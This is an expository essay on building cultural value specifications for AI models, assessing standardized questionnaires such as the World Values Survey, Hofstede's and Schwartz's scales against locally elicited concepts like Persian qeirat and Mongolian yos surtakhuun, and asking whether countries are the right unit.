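# Eliciting culturally grounded values for AI without relying on standardized questionnaires

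## What a value specification is and how questionnaires supply one

Cultural value alignment is the attempt to make an AI system behave in keeping with the values of a particular group of people, usually the population of a country. These systems are mostly large language models, the kind behind chatbots, and they favour certain values by default. *LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025) put 63 survey questions to ten models in eleven languages. Wherever the model came from, its answers leaned towards the values of a few countries, namely the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan. A developer who wants a model to suit users in Jordan or Kenya therefore needs another source for those users' values.

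A value specification usually comes from an international questionnaire. Critics object that a fixed list of questions can reveal only the values its designers thought to ask about. They prefer to start from the concepts people in the culture use themselves, gathered through fieldwork, workshops or locally developed psychology.

### Values and specifications

A value is a belief about what is worth pursuing or how one ought to act. It guides choices across situations, whereas an attitude or a norm usually concerns one kind of act or object. In *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, the psychologist Shalom H. Schwartz gives the example of honesty, which may matter at work, in sport, in politics and among strangers. He adds that people rank their values and that the trade-offs between them guide action. Going to church, for example, may serve tradition and security over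 pleasure and novelty. Schwartz's definition is narrower than the one above because it includes only goals, not ways of behaving. The wider definition is more useful for AI, since a developer mostly needs to know how a model ought to act.

A value specification is a written statement of values, detailed enough to train, instruct or test an AI system. "Parents deserve respect" is too vague to qualify. Suppose a developer wants a model to take parents' wishes seriously when young adults ask about careers. A written principle might tell the model to help look for a plan the family can accept when the user's plan conflicts with what the parents want. The developer could put the same principle in a system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's first message. A person or a second model could also score answers using a rubric based on the principle, with, for example,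 two points for acknowledging the parents' stake and none for dismissing it. Training examples pair a user's question with an answer worth imitating. Test items are similar, but the developer keeps them out of training and uses them afterwards to check the result.

### Four questionnaires

A standardized questionnaire is a set of questions and answer options given in the same form to every population. Four such questionnaires are most relevant here.

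The World Values Survey began as a European project. Jan Kerkhofs of the Catholic University of Leuven and Ruud de Moor of Tilburg University started its forerunner, according to the European Values Study's *Survey 1981*. The questions behind it included whether Europeans shared common values and whether Christian values still permeated their life and culture, according to the European Values Study's *History*. To write the questionnaire, a technical group read the literature on values and drew on in-depth interviews in England, group discussions in Germany and a polling archive in Paris. The group then tested a draft on 200 people in each of France, Great Britain, West Germany and Spain, according to the European Values Study's *Methods and sample*.

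The political scientist Ronald Inglehart, of the University of Michigan, built the World Values Survey out of that study, and the project has since worked in more than 120 societies. National teams have little freedom over the wording, because the core questionnaire is mandatory everywhere and, for the seventh wave (2017 to 2022), the survey supplied an English master version for them to translate. An eighth wave started in January 2024 and should run through 2026, according to the Center for Political Studies' *WVS World Values Survey*, but recent AI studies still rely on the seventh.

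A typical item is "How important is God in your life?", with answers from 1 to 10. The survey shows how answers to each item are distributed in each country. Inglehart and Christian Welzel also combined some of the items into two axes for mapping countries, one from traditional to secular-rational values and one from survival to self-expression. Schwartz objects that many items in such surveys record opinions on one topic, from which researchers then infer a value. He cites a test of Inglehart's short index of materialism in which researchers replaced the option "fighting rising prices" with "creating more jobs". This substantially changed the number of people who counted as materialists, although their deeper values presumably stayed the same.

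Geert Hofstede's Values Survey Module goes back to a study of employees at a single company, IBM. Gerlach and Eriksson (2021), in *Measuring Cultural Dimensions*, describe those employees as mostly well-paid, highly educated, male office workers. The origin still shows. In Geert Hofstede BV's *Values Survey Module 2013 Questionnaire* (2013), respondents picture an ideal job and rate how important it would be to "have a boss (direct superior) you can respect". Twenty-four such items yield six scores: individualism, power distance (how far people accept unequal power), masculinity, uncertainty avoidance, long-term orientation and indulgence. All six describe countries and cannot describe a person. For power distance, with $m_{07}$ standing for a country's mean answer to item 7 and so on, the score is, up to a constant,

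$$35\,(m_{07}-m_{02})+25\,(m_{20}-m_{23}).$$

Item 2 covers having a boss you respect, item 7 having a boss who consults you, item 20 subordinates' fear of contradicting their boss, and item 23 the view that nobody should have two bosses.

It is doubtful that those four answers belong together. Gerlach and Eriksson tested three of the six scales on 22,863 people, mostly students, in 57 countries. They calculated Cronbach's alpha, which measures how far the items of a scale rise and fall together and which researchers usually want above 0.70. It was 0.31 for indulgence, 0.04 for individualism and −0.71 for power distance. Restricting the sample to young female students, to make the countries more alike, did not make the scales reliable. Hofstede's published country scores rest mainly on older data, so an AI researcher who puts the 2013 items to a model and checks the answers against those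 scores is comparing results from two different instruments. Translations are another weakness, since Geert Hofstede's *VSM 2013* page offers versions from volunteers and states that nobody has checked their quality.

Schwartz reasoned that every society must meet the biological needs of individuals, the demands of coordinating with others and the needs of groups to survive. From these he derived ten values: power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation, self-direction, universalism, benevolence, tradition, conformity and security. He says they cover the contents he found in earlier theories, in questionnaires from different cultures and in religious and philosophical writing. On his first scale, respondents rate abstract terms. On the later ones, they read descriptions of a person and say how much that person is like them. For example, a conformity item in *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales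 with Instructions and an Introduction* (Schwartz, 2021) reads "It is important to her never to annoy anyone". Each respondent gets a score on each of the ten values (or 19 in the newest version), usually adjusted for that person's average answer because some people rate everything as important. Schwartz checks translations of three of his four scales himself, typically over three rounds of translating into the language and back.

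The Moral Foundations Questionnaire covers only moral judgement. Jesse Graham, Jonathan Haidt and colleagues published it in 2011 to test a theory that Haidt and Craig Joseph had based on evolutionary psychology and anthropology, including Richard Shweder's fieldwork in Orissa, India. Respondents rate how relevant considerations such as "Whether or not someone suffered emotionally" are when they decide what is right or wrong, then agree or disagree with moral statements. They receive scores for care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, each the average of six items. A 2023 revision by Mohammad Atari and colleagues splits fairness into equality and proportionality.

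### From survey answers to a model

Researchers first choose items a model can sensibly answer. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, took 101 questions from the World Values Survey and dropped any that mentioned a country's own parties, its local institutions or the respondent's neighbourhood. This is reasonable, since a model has no neighbourhood, but it removes some of the most local content before the test starts. Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026), in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, used only one item, the one about God. They left out questions on homosexuality and abortion partly because models might refuse to answer them.

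Then comes the collecting of answers. Czolgowski and Iyasele gave each model a demographic profile, such as an American man aged 30 to 49 with a medium level of education, and asked the question 100 times to obtain a spread. Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026), in *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, argue that direct survey questions often draw bland, cautious replies. They rewrote the items as everyday dilemmas and read off the probability the model gave to each option. (Models' survey answers also shift with the wording, which is a problem for any version of the procedure.)

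The third step is to measure the distance between model and country. Comparing averages is quick but can mislead. Suppose a question has four ordered options, people spread their answers across all of them, and the model always picks the second:

| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Option 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% |
| Model | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| People, running total | 40% | 70% | 90% | 100% |
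| Model, running total | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Difference | 40% | 30% | 10% | 0% |

Both averages are exactly 2, so on that measure the model is perfect. The normalized Wasserstein distance, which many of these studies use, adds up the differences between the running totals and divides by the largest sum possible. For $K$ options, with $F_H$ and $F_M$ the running totals for humans and model,

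$$\hat{W}_1=\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K-1}\left|F_H(k)-F_M(k)\right|.$$

Here that gives (0.4 + 0.3 + 0.1) / 3, or about 0.27, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (everyone at one end, the model at the other). The result reflects how much of one bar chart would have to be moved, and how far, to match the other.

The easiest way to narrow the gap is to change the prompt. Wedgwood and colleagues tested several prompts across 13 combinations of language and country. Asking in the local language alone hardly helped, and for three of their four models it made the fit slightly worse. Telling OpenAI's GPT-5.4 that the user came from the country cut the average distance from 0.343 to 0.336. Having the model answer as a person from there cut it from 0.344 to 0.313. Asking it to predict how such a person would answer gave the best result, 0.270. Prediction also worked best for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash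 and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, while the choice among the three framings made little difference for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. The gains were largest on religiosity, gender roles and work, while answers about trust in institutions and democracy remained hard to match. The success of prediction is a slight problem for anyone hoping to instil values, because predicting what Jordanians tell an interviewer is a different skill from advising a Jordanian well.

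Others change the model itself. Dang and colleagues shifted the internal activations of three open models along Inglehart and Welzel's two axes, and found that shifting a model along one axis also moved it along the other. Fine-tuning, which means further training on a small set of examples, is more common. Czolgowski and Iyasele took the five profiles that the Polish model Bielik-11B matched worst, all of them American, and trained it on those groups' most common answers to 236 non-religious questions. They then tested it on the God item, which it had not seen in training. Before training, 37% of the real middle-aged American men described above chose 10, while Bielik gave 5 about nine times in ten. Training reduced the distance for this profile from 0.365 to 0.289, and the distance also fell for the other four.

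The repair increased Bielik's average distance from the Chinese profiles by half, and the five groups the model then matched worst were all older Chinese people. The same fine-tuning moved Qwen3-4B, a smaller Chinese model, further from four of the five Chinese profiles it was supposed to match better. Training on the most common answer also teaches a model nothing about the people who answered differently. *Aligned but Flattened* (2026), which likewise fine-tuned models on World Values Survey answers, reports a trade-off between cultural alignment and diversity.

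This procedure uses the survey answers as both training examples and test items, and the value specification is effectively a table of percentages. The table doesn't record what a respondent meant by choosing 10 on the question about God, or how a model should use that answer when someone asks whether to work during a religious festival.

### Emic and etic

In 1954 the linguist Kenneth Pike coined the terms "etic" and "emic" by shortening "phonetic" and "phonemic". Phonetics sorts speech sounds by categories that fit any language, while phonemics studies the differences that speakers of one language use to tell words apart. English speakers let out a puff of air after the *p* in "pin" but not after the *p* in "spin", and they rarely notice because no two English words differ in that alone. In Hindi, the same puff distinguishes *phal* (fruit) from *pal* (moment). Pike extended the two terms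 to human behaviour in general. An etic description uses an outside observer's concepts, which are meant to apply to every culture, while an emic description uses the concepts that members of a culture use themselves. A Jordanian sociologist who codes World Values Survey interviews in Amman is still doing etic work, because the survey's concepts are meant to apply to every culture.

All four questionnaires are etic in this sense. Schwartz's scales, for instance, place "honoring parents and elders" under conformity, which he defines as holding back impulses that might upset others or break social rules. Someone who grew up with the Confucian idea of *xiao*, filial piety, may see the same conduct as gratitude, or as care owed even to the dead.

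Indigenous psychology develops its concepts and methods within the culture it studies. A Chinese indigenous psychology would begin with *xiao* (filial piety). In the Philippines, Virgilio Enriquez built an indigenous psychology from the 1970s onwards around *kapwa*, a sense of the self as shared with others, instead of translating imported scales.

The choice affects both fidelity to local concepts and comparability between cultures. A specification that starts from *xiao* can give a model a user's view of what she owes her parents and why, which a fixed list may have no item for. But Czolgowski and Iyasele could see that helping American profiles had hurt Chinese ones only because interviewers had asked people in both countries the same question. That kind of check needs a shared scale on which the same score means the same thing in both places.

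## How to tell whether an imported questionnaire misses local values

A questionnaire can miss local values in three ways. It may have no question about a value. It may have a question in which the translation of a key word differs in meaning from the original. Or the questions may all be there and well translated, but people's answers don't group together as the scoring assumes, so a score for "loyalty" doesn't measure any one thing. A developer would fix the first problem by writing new questions, the second by rewording existing ones, and the third by ignoring the scores and using the answers to individual questions.

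Researchers typically check a questionnaire with factor analysis, which groups questions whose answers rise and fall together, but this can't reveal values that the questionnaire never asks about. The Association for Psychological Science's *Complexities and Lessons in Researching Culture-Specific Experiences* gives the example of awe. If a scale written in one culture leaves out part of what awe involves in another, analyzing the answers won't reveal the missing part. To find a missing value, researchers need a second list of values from another source.

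### Values that are not on the list

The best-known attempt to get a second list began with two sets of results that agreed closely. In 1980 the psychologist Michael Harris Bond, who worked in Hong Kong, was comparing students from nine countries on the Rokeach Value Survey, an American questionnaire. At Hofstede's suggestion, he analysed country averages instead of individual answers and found four dimensions, each correlated with one of Hofstede's. They published the match, but they also wondered, as Hofstede told a congress of cross-cultural psychologists in 2014, whether their results agreed only because the researchers behind them were all Western.

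Bond and seven Chinese scholars listed 40 values important in Chinese culture, among them thrift, persistence, a sense of shame and protecting one's "face". Local colleagues gave this Chinese Value Survey to 50 male and 50 female students in each of 22 countries. The team averaged the answers for each country and looked for values whose averages rose and fell together from one country to the next. They found four factors and published them in 1987 under the collective author name Chinese Culture Connection.

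Three of the factors correlated with Hofstede's power distance, individualism and masculinity. The other, which Bond named Confucian work dynamism, matched nothing in Hofstede's data. Countries at one end put more weight on persistence, thrift, a sense of shame and ordering relationships by status. Countries at the other end put more weight on personal steadiness, protecting face, respect for tradition and returning greetings, favours and gifts. Countries' positions on this factor correlated .70 with their economic growth from 1965 to 1984, which is high for a measure of values. Hofstede renamed the factor long-term orientation and added it to his own four dimensions.

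The Chinese list also had a gap, since none of its factors corresponded to uncertainty avoidance, the dimension that describes how uneasy people are with ambiguity. Hofstede attributes both gaps to relevant questions missing from the questionnaires. He considers each missed dimension as important as the ones found with the same questionnaire. A locally written list can therefore be incomplete too, and the study supports comparing the two lists more than replacing the Western one with the Chinese one.

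In 2003, Tony Fang objected that the new dimension sets Confucian virtues such as thrift and respect for tradition against each other, whereas Chinese thought treats them as complementary. He also argued that many of the 40 values overlap so much in meaning that they are redundant. Minkov and Hofstede reply in *Hofstede's Fifth Dimension* (2010) that Fang inferred this redundancy from reading the Chinese words and cited no data on whether people's answers overlap. They add that because the study compared nations, it doesn't matter whether two values go together among Chinese individuals.

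This is a fair defence of the statistics, but it should worry anyone who wants to use the dimension to instruct a model. We can't infer how a Chinese person sees the relation between thrift and tradition from a pattern across 22 national averages. A developer who wrote "prefer thrift to tradition" into a specification for Chinese users would be misreading the finding, and those users might find the instruction very odd.

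Scholars wrote the Chinese Value Survey, and their idea of Chinese values may owe more to Confucian texts than a bus driver's would. The respondents were students, and for those outside East Asia, the survey was itself an imported questionnaire.

Later work offers some support for standardized questionnaires. Minkov and Hofstede searched the World Values Survey for items resembling those that defined the Chinese dimension, and found ten with data from 38 countries. They expected one factor and got two. The second was about family cohesion, but the first resembled the Chinese dimension, with thrift and perseverance as qualities to encourage in children at one end and service to others, national pride and religious faith at the other. In the 13 countries with scores on both measures, its correlation with the original dimension was .81, ignoring the arbitrary sign. Most of the answers dated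 from 1998 and 1999, so a survey of European origin had contained much of the material for years.

However, they knew what to look for only because of the Chinese list. Some of their substitutes are also loose, such as the importance of serving others in place of returning favours, and no available item covered tradition directly. Minkov, Bond and colleagues (2018), in *A Reconsideration of Hofstede's Fifth Dimension*, concede that the dimension lacks theoretical coherence and offer a statistically similar but more focused replacement built on data from 54 countries.

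In *Foundations of morality in Iran*, Atari, Graham and Dehghani (2020) tested an imported questionnaire against what people said in interviews, running six studies with a total of 1,945 participants. They began with the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which Graham had helped to write. They checked whether answers to the Persian translation had the structure the theory predicts, and compared Iranians' scores with Americans'. They then interviewed Iranians about moral values in general. *Qeirat*, a set of values about guarding and protecting female relatives, romantic partners, the wider family and the country, came up in these interviews. They went on to measure how qeirat relates to other traits and beliefs, and whether it helps to explain anything practical in Iranian life. They conclude that Iranians probably have a moral foundation beyond the five in the questionnaire.

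The later steps are important because interviews alone can't show that a questionnaire has missed something. Qeirat might have been the Persian name for a mixture of loyalty, authority and sanctity, all of which the questionnaire covers. A value counts as missing only if measuring it adds information that the existing scores lack.

A separate project also found qeirat important, but treated it as something closer to an emotion, whereas the first team treated it as a set of values. *Gheirat as a Complex Emotional Reaction to Relational Boundary Violations* (2023), by Pooya Razavi and colleagues, uses another spelling of the same Persian word. It reports four studies with 1,107 Iranian adults, which combined interviews, surveys and an experiment. Razavi's team describes qeirat as an emotional reaction, with a moral side, to someone threatening, betraying or intruding on a close relationship.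 It is tied to *namoos*, the people or things a person feels protective of, such as a partner, a sister, a religion or a country. A value specification should focus on the belief behind the emotion, which is that people ought to protect their *namoos* and that others ought not to cross certain lines.

English has no direct equivalent of the Persian word "gheirat", and earlier writers had made do with "jealousy" or "honor". Razavi's team didn't assume it was a version of either. They first asked people what the experience was like, then went through the existing Western measures item by item. From a standard list of 60 emotion words, they kept the 25 that fitted what interviewees had described. The available scales for how people interpret a situation that provokes gheirat were too narrow, so the team wrote their own.

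Atari, Graham and colleagues revised the Moral Foundations Questionnaire in 2023, partly in response to criticism based on more diverse samples. None of its six scores measures qeirat, although its lead author had published the Iranian study three years earlier. This is understandable, because a questionnaire meant for many countries mostly has room for values found in many countries. But a developer who relied on the newest version to fill the gap would still learn nothing about qeirat.

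### Words that cover different ground

Many questionnaires ask, in some form, what is moral. Mongolian had no word equivalent to the European "morality" until the beginning of the Soviet era, when translators coined *yos surtakhuun*. They combined *yos*, which covers rules, customs and etiquette and roughly means the proper Mongolian way of doing things, with *surtakhuun*, "those things that have been taught". *Yos surtakhuun* is now both the dictionary translation and an everyday term.

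Berniūnas (2019), in *Mongolian yos surtakhuun and WEIRD "morality"*, wanted to know what the term brings to mind. ("WEIRD" stands for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic, the sort of society that most psychology studies.) He asked 95 people, mainly students at the National University of Mongolia, for free lists, in which people name whatever examples they can think of. One group of 46 listed behaviour that is *yos surtakhuun*, and the other 49 listed behaviour that is *yos surtakhuungui*, or "immoral". He compared the second set with lists from 60 Americans and 57 Chinese in an earlier study, Dranseika, Berniūnas and Silius (2018), in *Immorality and Bu Daode, Unculturedness and Bu Wenming*. The Chinese participants listed behaviour that is *bu daode*, the usual translation of "immoral". These were the most common answers, with the share of people who gave each:

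| Mongolia (*yos surtakhuungui*) | United States ("immoral") | China (*bu daode*) |
|---|---|---|
| Being disrespectful, 33% | Killing, 82% | Being loud, 49% |
| Lying, 16% | Stealing, 78% | Littering, 47% |
| Disturbing or burdening others, 16% | Cheating, 42% | Spitting, 42% |
| Being uncultured, 14% | Rape, 40% | Cutting in line, 26% |

Two of the Mongolians and one of the Chinese mentioned killing. Respect also came first on the positive Mongolian list, where 41% named it.

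The Mongolian percentages look low partly because Berniūnas put the task at the end of a longer questionnaire and people wrote only about three items each, whereas the American and Chinese instructions asked for at least five. He also warns that herders and older people might answer differently from young students in the capital. The order of the answers is more informative than the percentages, and respect leads both Mongolian lists by a wide margin.

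Dranseika and colleagues asked other participants to list "uncultured" behaviour. In American English, only stealing appeared among both the ten most common immoral acts and the ten most common uncultured ones. In Chinese, the top-ten lists for *bu daode* ("immoral") and *bu wenming* ("uncultured") shared seven acts. The team then tried two other translations of "immoral", *bu lunli* (roughly "unethical") and *bu hefa* ("illegal"), and decided that neither was suitable. A different translator may therefore not solve the problem, because Chinese may have no good equivalent of "immoral".

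The translation of a single word can greatly affect survey answers. Dranseika and colleagues cite a study by Emma Buchtel and colleagues in which 70% of participants in Beijing called spitting in the street immoral, compared with 11% of Westerners. Only 42% of the Beijing participants called killing a person immoral, compared with 81% of Westerners. A plausible explanation is that *bu daode*, the Chinese term for "immoral", suggests uncivilized conduct, and that killing is too grave, or the wrong sort of offence, for the word. A developer who fine-tuned a model on these answers without knowing this would wrongly teach it that most people in Beijing don't object to murder.

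Translating the questionnaire into Chinese and back wouldn't reveal the fault, because *bu daode* reliably comes back as "immoral". Berniūnas advises against trusting dictionaries. Citing the linguist Anna Wierzbicka, he notes that many languages lack words for "moral" or even for "right" and "wrong", whereas words for "good", "bad" and "ought" are found across very different languages. It is therefore probably safer to ask whether doing a particular thing is bad than whether it is immoral.

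### Items that group together differently

In the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, answers to items about the same moral area, such as loyalty, should correlate. In large Western samples, mostly American, they do. *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures*, a review that covers nine articles on the questionnaire, reports poor results elsewhere. When researchers fitted the five-area model to answers from 27 countries, the calculation did not reach a solution. A comparison of Iranian and American answers did not support the assumption that the same score means the same thing in both countries.

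Akhtar (2023) tested the questionnaire in a Muslim society and found that items grouped by question format rather than by moral area. If answers split between the relevance ratings and the agree-or-disagree statements, they may reflect how a person uses rating scales more than what the person values. Averaging loyalty items of both kinds then gives a number that is hard to interpret. Hofstede's power distance scale has a similar defect.

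Answers that group poorly can still be useful. The same review reports that adding the Persian version of the questionnaire to a short personality test slightly improved predictions of who in an Iranian sample believed conspiracy theories about COVID-19. Poor grouping also doesn't show that a value is absent, since people may care a great deal about loyalty without caring about it in the combination the designers expected.

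An unexpected grouping may be worth investigating. When Berniūnas showed his lists to Mongolian friends, one explained, unprompted, that lying shows disrespect. A Western questionnaire would normally classify lying under honesty or fairness. One friend's remark is thin evidence, as Berniūnas acknowledges, but it suggests what to ask next.

### The case for universal values

Defenders of universal theories can accept most of this and still deny that anything important is missing. They would say that words differ and some questionnaires are badly made, but the underlying values are much the same everywhere. A good deal of evidence supports this view.

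In *Are there different moral domains?*, Berniūnas, Dranseika and Sousa (2016) gave 266 students in Mongolia short stories about hitting, insulting, cheating, stealing, betrayal and other acts, chosen to represent the five areas of moral foundations theory. Each student read two stories and said whether the act in each was wrong. Those who called an act wrong were then asked whether it would still be wrong if a respected authority approved of it, and whether it would be wrong in a country where everybody accepted it. The researchers counted a student as judging the act morally wrong, rather than merely against convention, if the student answered yes to both questions. Of the 43 students who read about hitting, 41 called it wrong, and 34 of those answered yes to both questions. Of the 51 who read about stealing, 48 called it wrong, and 35 of those answered yes to both.

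Students moralized acts from all five areas, although they were divided on whether two of the acts, one involving the Dalai Lama and one involving citizenship, were wrong. So young Mongolians do condemn harm and unfairness, even though these rarely come to mind when they hear *yos surtakhuungui*. The free lists show what people apply the word to and what is most salient, meaning what they mention often and early, but can't show that people lack a value they didn't mention.

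There is similar evidence from Iran, where one might expect qeirat to produce large differences. *Iranian and American Moral Judgments for Everyday Dilemmas Are Mostly Similar* (Yazdanpanah, Soltani and colleagues, 2021) compared how people in the two countries judged ordinary moral problems and found that they mostly agreed. A distinctive local value evidently leaves many everyday judgements unchanged.

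Schwartz tested whether his list of values was complete. While developing his first survey, he invited researchers in the participating countries to add any locally important values he had left out, then analysed the additions together with the original items. The additions fell among existing values with similar meanings, and no eleventh kind of value appeared. This is better evidence than Schwartz's own assurance, because the researchers he invited were the people best placed to spot an omission.

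The question remains open, though. Those researchers had Schwartz's list in front of them, which may have shaped their idea of what a value looks like. His method also places values close together on a map if people rate them similarly, so any single new value will always have neighbours. Revealing a new kind of value would take several related additions in an otherwise empty part of the map.

In a similar study in Turkey, Zahide Karakitapoğlu-Aygün and Olcay İmamoğlu (2002) asked students and adults about a mixture of Schwartz's values and local ones. The answers formed five groups: universalism, benevolence, self-enhancement, tradition together with religiosity, and a group the researchers called normative patterning. Most of these are recognizable from Schwartz's theory, but normative patterning has no exact counterpart in his list, although it is close to conformity. His universal scheme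 fits these answers quite well, though some of its categories have different boundaries.

People across cultures also seem to rank the broad values in much the same order. Schwartz and Anat Bardi (2001) compared teachers and students in more than 50 countries and found that benevolence, self-direction and universalism usually came near the top, and power, tradition and stimulation near the bottom. If that is right, many of the differences between cultures are variations on a common ranking, and a model with sensible general values would already partly reflect the values of each culture.

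Oliver Scott Curry and his colleagues avoided questionnaires entirely. Curry's theory is that morality consists of solutions to problems of cooperation, and it predicts that people everywhere will approve of seven things: helping family, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing things fairly and respecting others' property. In 2019 his team published a search of ethnographies, the written accounts of anthropologists' fieldwork, from 60 societies. They found 962 passages in which people judged one of the seven, and in 961 of them the judgement was favourable. (The exception came from Chuuk in Micronesia, where stealing openly could earn admiration as a show of dominance.)

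This is impressive evidence that the seven rules are widespread, but it doesn't show that they are sufficient, because the coders looked only for those seven and could not have found an eighth. Answers to a fixed questionnaire have the same limitation.

### Whether a universal category is enough

Even if every local value fits into some universal category, researchers still have to show that the category is enough to guide a model's behavior. Minkov and Hofstede quote with approval a remark by Schwartz and Lilach Sagiv that the meaning of a value shows in how it correlates with other values. By that standard, placing a local value next to conformity on Schwartz's map is enough to capture it. This standard is reasonable for comparing countries but much too loose for giving advice, since people acting on two strongly correlated values may need to do different things. For example, thrift and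 perseverance correlate across countries, but "save your money" and "don't give up" are different pieces of advice.

Respect in Mongolia, *khündlekh*, is a good test case. Berniūnas's participants and friends connected it with deference to elders and parents, keeping the natural environment clean, honesty, and *gai bolokhgüi* (not being a burden or nuisance to others). Schwartz's scheme covers all of these, but under different values. Deference to parents and elders counts as conformity, protecting the environment as universalism, and honesty as benevolence. A profile of scores would list these separately, without showing that they belong to one Mongolian idea. It would also omit people's reasons for holding them. Berniūnas describes a belief that spirit masters own the land and that people are only guests on it, which is not the usual reason for a high universalism score.

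Suppose a student in Ulaanbaatar asks a chatbot whether to go back to her supervisor with another question. She worries that troubling a senior person without good reason is disrespectful. An answer based only on her country's high conformity score might tell her to be polite and follow the supervisor's instructions, which isn't wrong but doesn't address her worry. With information about *gai bolokhgüi*, the chatbot could identify that worry and might help her work out what she can solve alone and put the rest into one well-prepared message.

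The category does even less well with qeirat. It might come under family, group and bravery in Curry's theory, and Iranian psychologists have already put the questionnaire based on that theory into Persian, in *Morality-as-Cooperation Theory in Iran*. But how strongly Iranians feel qeirat depends on what has happened and to whom. Some violations provoke it strongly whichever relative is involved, while others provoke a weaker reaction that varies from one relative to another. A score for "helping family" has no place for such distinctions. A model that relied on it could easily misjudge why a man is so upset about a stranger's messages to his sister. (Understanding qeirat is one thing and encouraging it is another. Many people, Iranians included, object to men guarding women, and the score can't settle that either.)

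Universalists could fairly reply that nobody designed these categories to guide a chatbot, and that people can always add local details under them. That seems right, and the categories are probably best used this way, as headings. Shared headings make it easier to compare one country's specification with another's, while the local concepts under them provide the instructions. The results on everyday dilemmas suggest that this needn't be an enormous job, because the details are needed mainly where local judgements differ from what the model would do anyway.

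To check a particular case, a researcher can write two answers to a realistic request, one using only the universal category and the other using the local concept. The researcher then shows both to people from the culture without telling them which is which. If they see no difference that matters to them, the category is good enough for that kind of request.

### Deciding whether a questionnaire will do

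These checks can be put in a sensible order, with the cheapest ones early:

1. Write down the requests for which the specification should make a difference. If the aim is only to compare countries, or to set a rough default such as how readily a model brings up religion, an established questionnaire may be all that is needed.

2. Look for published analyses of the questionnaire in the country and language concerned. If the answers don't group as intended, use the answers to single questions and leave the scores alone.

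3. Collect a second list from people who haven't seen the questionnaire. Ask them in their own language, and include people other than scholars and students. Free lists will show what comes to mind first, and a few interviews will help to bring out values that people take for granted.

4. Compare the second list with the questionnaire, item by item. If a value that people mention often has no matching item, find out whether it is only a local name for something the questionnaire already covers. The Iranian researchers did this by measuring qeirat alongside the existing scores.

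5. Test the key words of the translation. Ask one group for examples of the translated word and another for examples of the original. If the most common examples differ as much as killing and being loud, replace the word with descriptions of particular acts.

6. For values that fit a universal category only roughly, run the comparison of two answers described above.

If the questionnaire passes, it can be used. If it fails on a few values, it can be kept for comparison, with local material added for those values. If the missing values bear on most of the requests in the first step, it is better to build the specification from local concepts, then use the questionnaire to check for anything the local list may have left out.

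## Deciding whose values to elicit and on what terms

A developer building a specification from local concepts needs to know whom to ask. Most studies of values and AI sort people by country. *Cultures and Persons* (2019) explains that psychologists settled on nations for purely practical reasons, because survey answers are easy to average by country and figures on national wealth or inequality are readily available for comparison. A language group, a religious community, a region or the users of one product might suit a developer better.

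### How much a country explains

To measure how much people's answers differ across countries, researchers split the total variation into variation between country averages, $B$, and variation among people within a country, $W$. The share between countries is $B/(B+W)$.

Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, found more agreement than disagreement about values across countries. They analysed three datasets: ratings by 41,968 students and teachers in 67 countries, responses to a later Schwartz questionnaire from 42,359 people in 19 European countries, and World Values Survey answers from 84,887 people in 62 countries. Only conformity values looked like good candidates for values that members of a culture share. Hanel, Maio and colleagues (2018), in *Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation*, report that country explained on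 average only 2% to 12% of the differences between individuals.

Suppose the share is 10% and scores follow a bell curve. If we pick two countries at random and then one person from each, the person from the higher-scoring country will have the higher score about 60% of the time. A coin toss would give 50%. (Some of the variation within countries is only noise, since the same person may answer 6 one day and 7 the next, so these figures probably understate the real differences between countries a little.)

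Akaliyski, Welzel and colleagues (2021), in *On “Nationology”*, defend the nation as a unit for studying culture. They argue that culture is collective by definition, and that averaging removes the noise in individual answers. According to a World Values Survey summary, when they averaged people's answers by town or region, nations accounted for most of the remaining variation, and ethnic, linguistic and religious groups explained almost nothing more.

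This result is compatible with the small shares above. Averaging the answers of $n$ randomly chosen people from a country divides the variation within countries by $n$, so the share between countries becomes

$$\frac{B}{B+W/n}.$$

If the share is 10% among individuals and each group has 100 people, this gives 10 / (10 + 0.9), or about 92%. The 92% is relevant for comparing populations, but a chatbot talks to one person at a time, so its developer should pay more attention to the 10%.

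Taras, Steel and Kirkman (2016), in *Does Country Equate with Culture?*, combined 558 studies that used Hofstede's questionnaire or similar ones, and compared the average scores of the samples. Between 79% and 84% of the variation in these averages lay within countries. Occupation accounted for about half of the variation in power distance, more than country did. The averages may have varied this much within countries because the samples were particular groups, such as students or managers, surveyed in different decades. The exact figures deserve some caution, since the power distance items had poor internal consistency in Gerlach and Eriksson's test.

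Country seems to matter more to how closely AI models match people's answers on concrete questions than on abstract values. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026) compared ten models' answers with those of 50,116 people in 30 countries who took part in the European Social Survey. The questions covered practical matters, such as climate change and trust in the United Nations, as well as 21 items from Schwartz's values questionnaire. Each person received an alignment score from 0 to 1 for each model, based on how close their answers were. Country alone explained between 7.3% and 27.8% of the variation in these scores, depending on the model, which was roughly as much as 15 social characteristics, including education, income and religion, explained together. On the Schwartz items alone, country explained much less for most models.

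Hanel and colleagues asked 630 people, mostly students, in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom to describe situations in which particular values were important. The typical behaviour differed between countries in several cases. In a second study of 677 people, participants could still match behaviour to the right value when the examples came only from another country. The team also cites research in which Turkish people valued equality as much as other Europeans did but supported gender equality less strongly. A developer working country by country should therefore ask people what they think one ought to do, as well as which values they hold.

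### Choosing the group

People in different countries also disagree about which groups matter. Van Liemt, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Perspectives and Expectations for Generative AI*, asked 5,629 people in 13 countries to pick the three identities most important to their culture from a list of 19. Religion or tradition came first with 48%, ahead of family (39%), nationality (36%) and ethnicity or tribe (34%). In Nigeria, 70% chose ethnicity or tribe and 27% chose nationality. Taras and colleagues point out that the British created modern Nigeria in 1914 by merging two colonies for administrative convenience, which may help explain this result.

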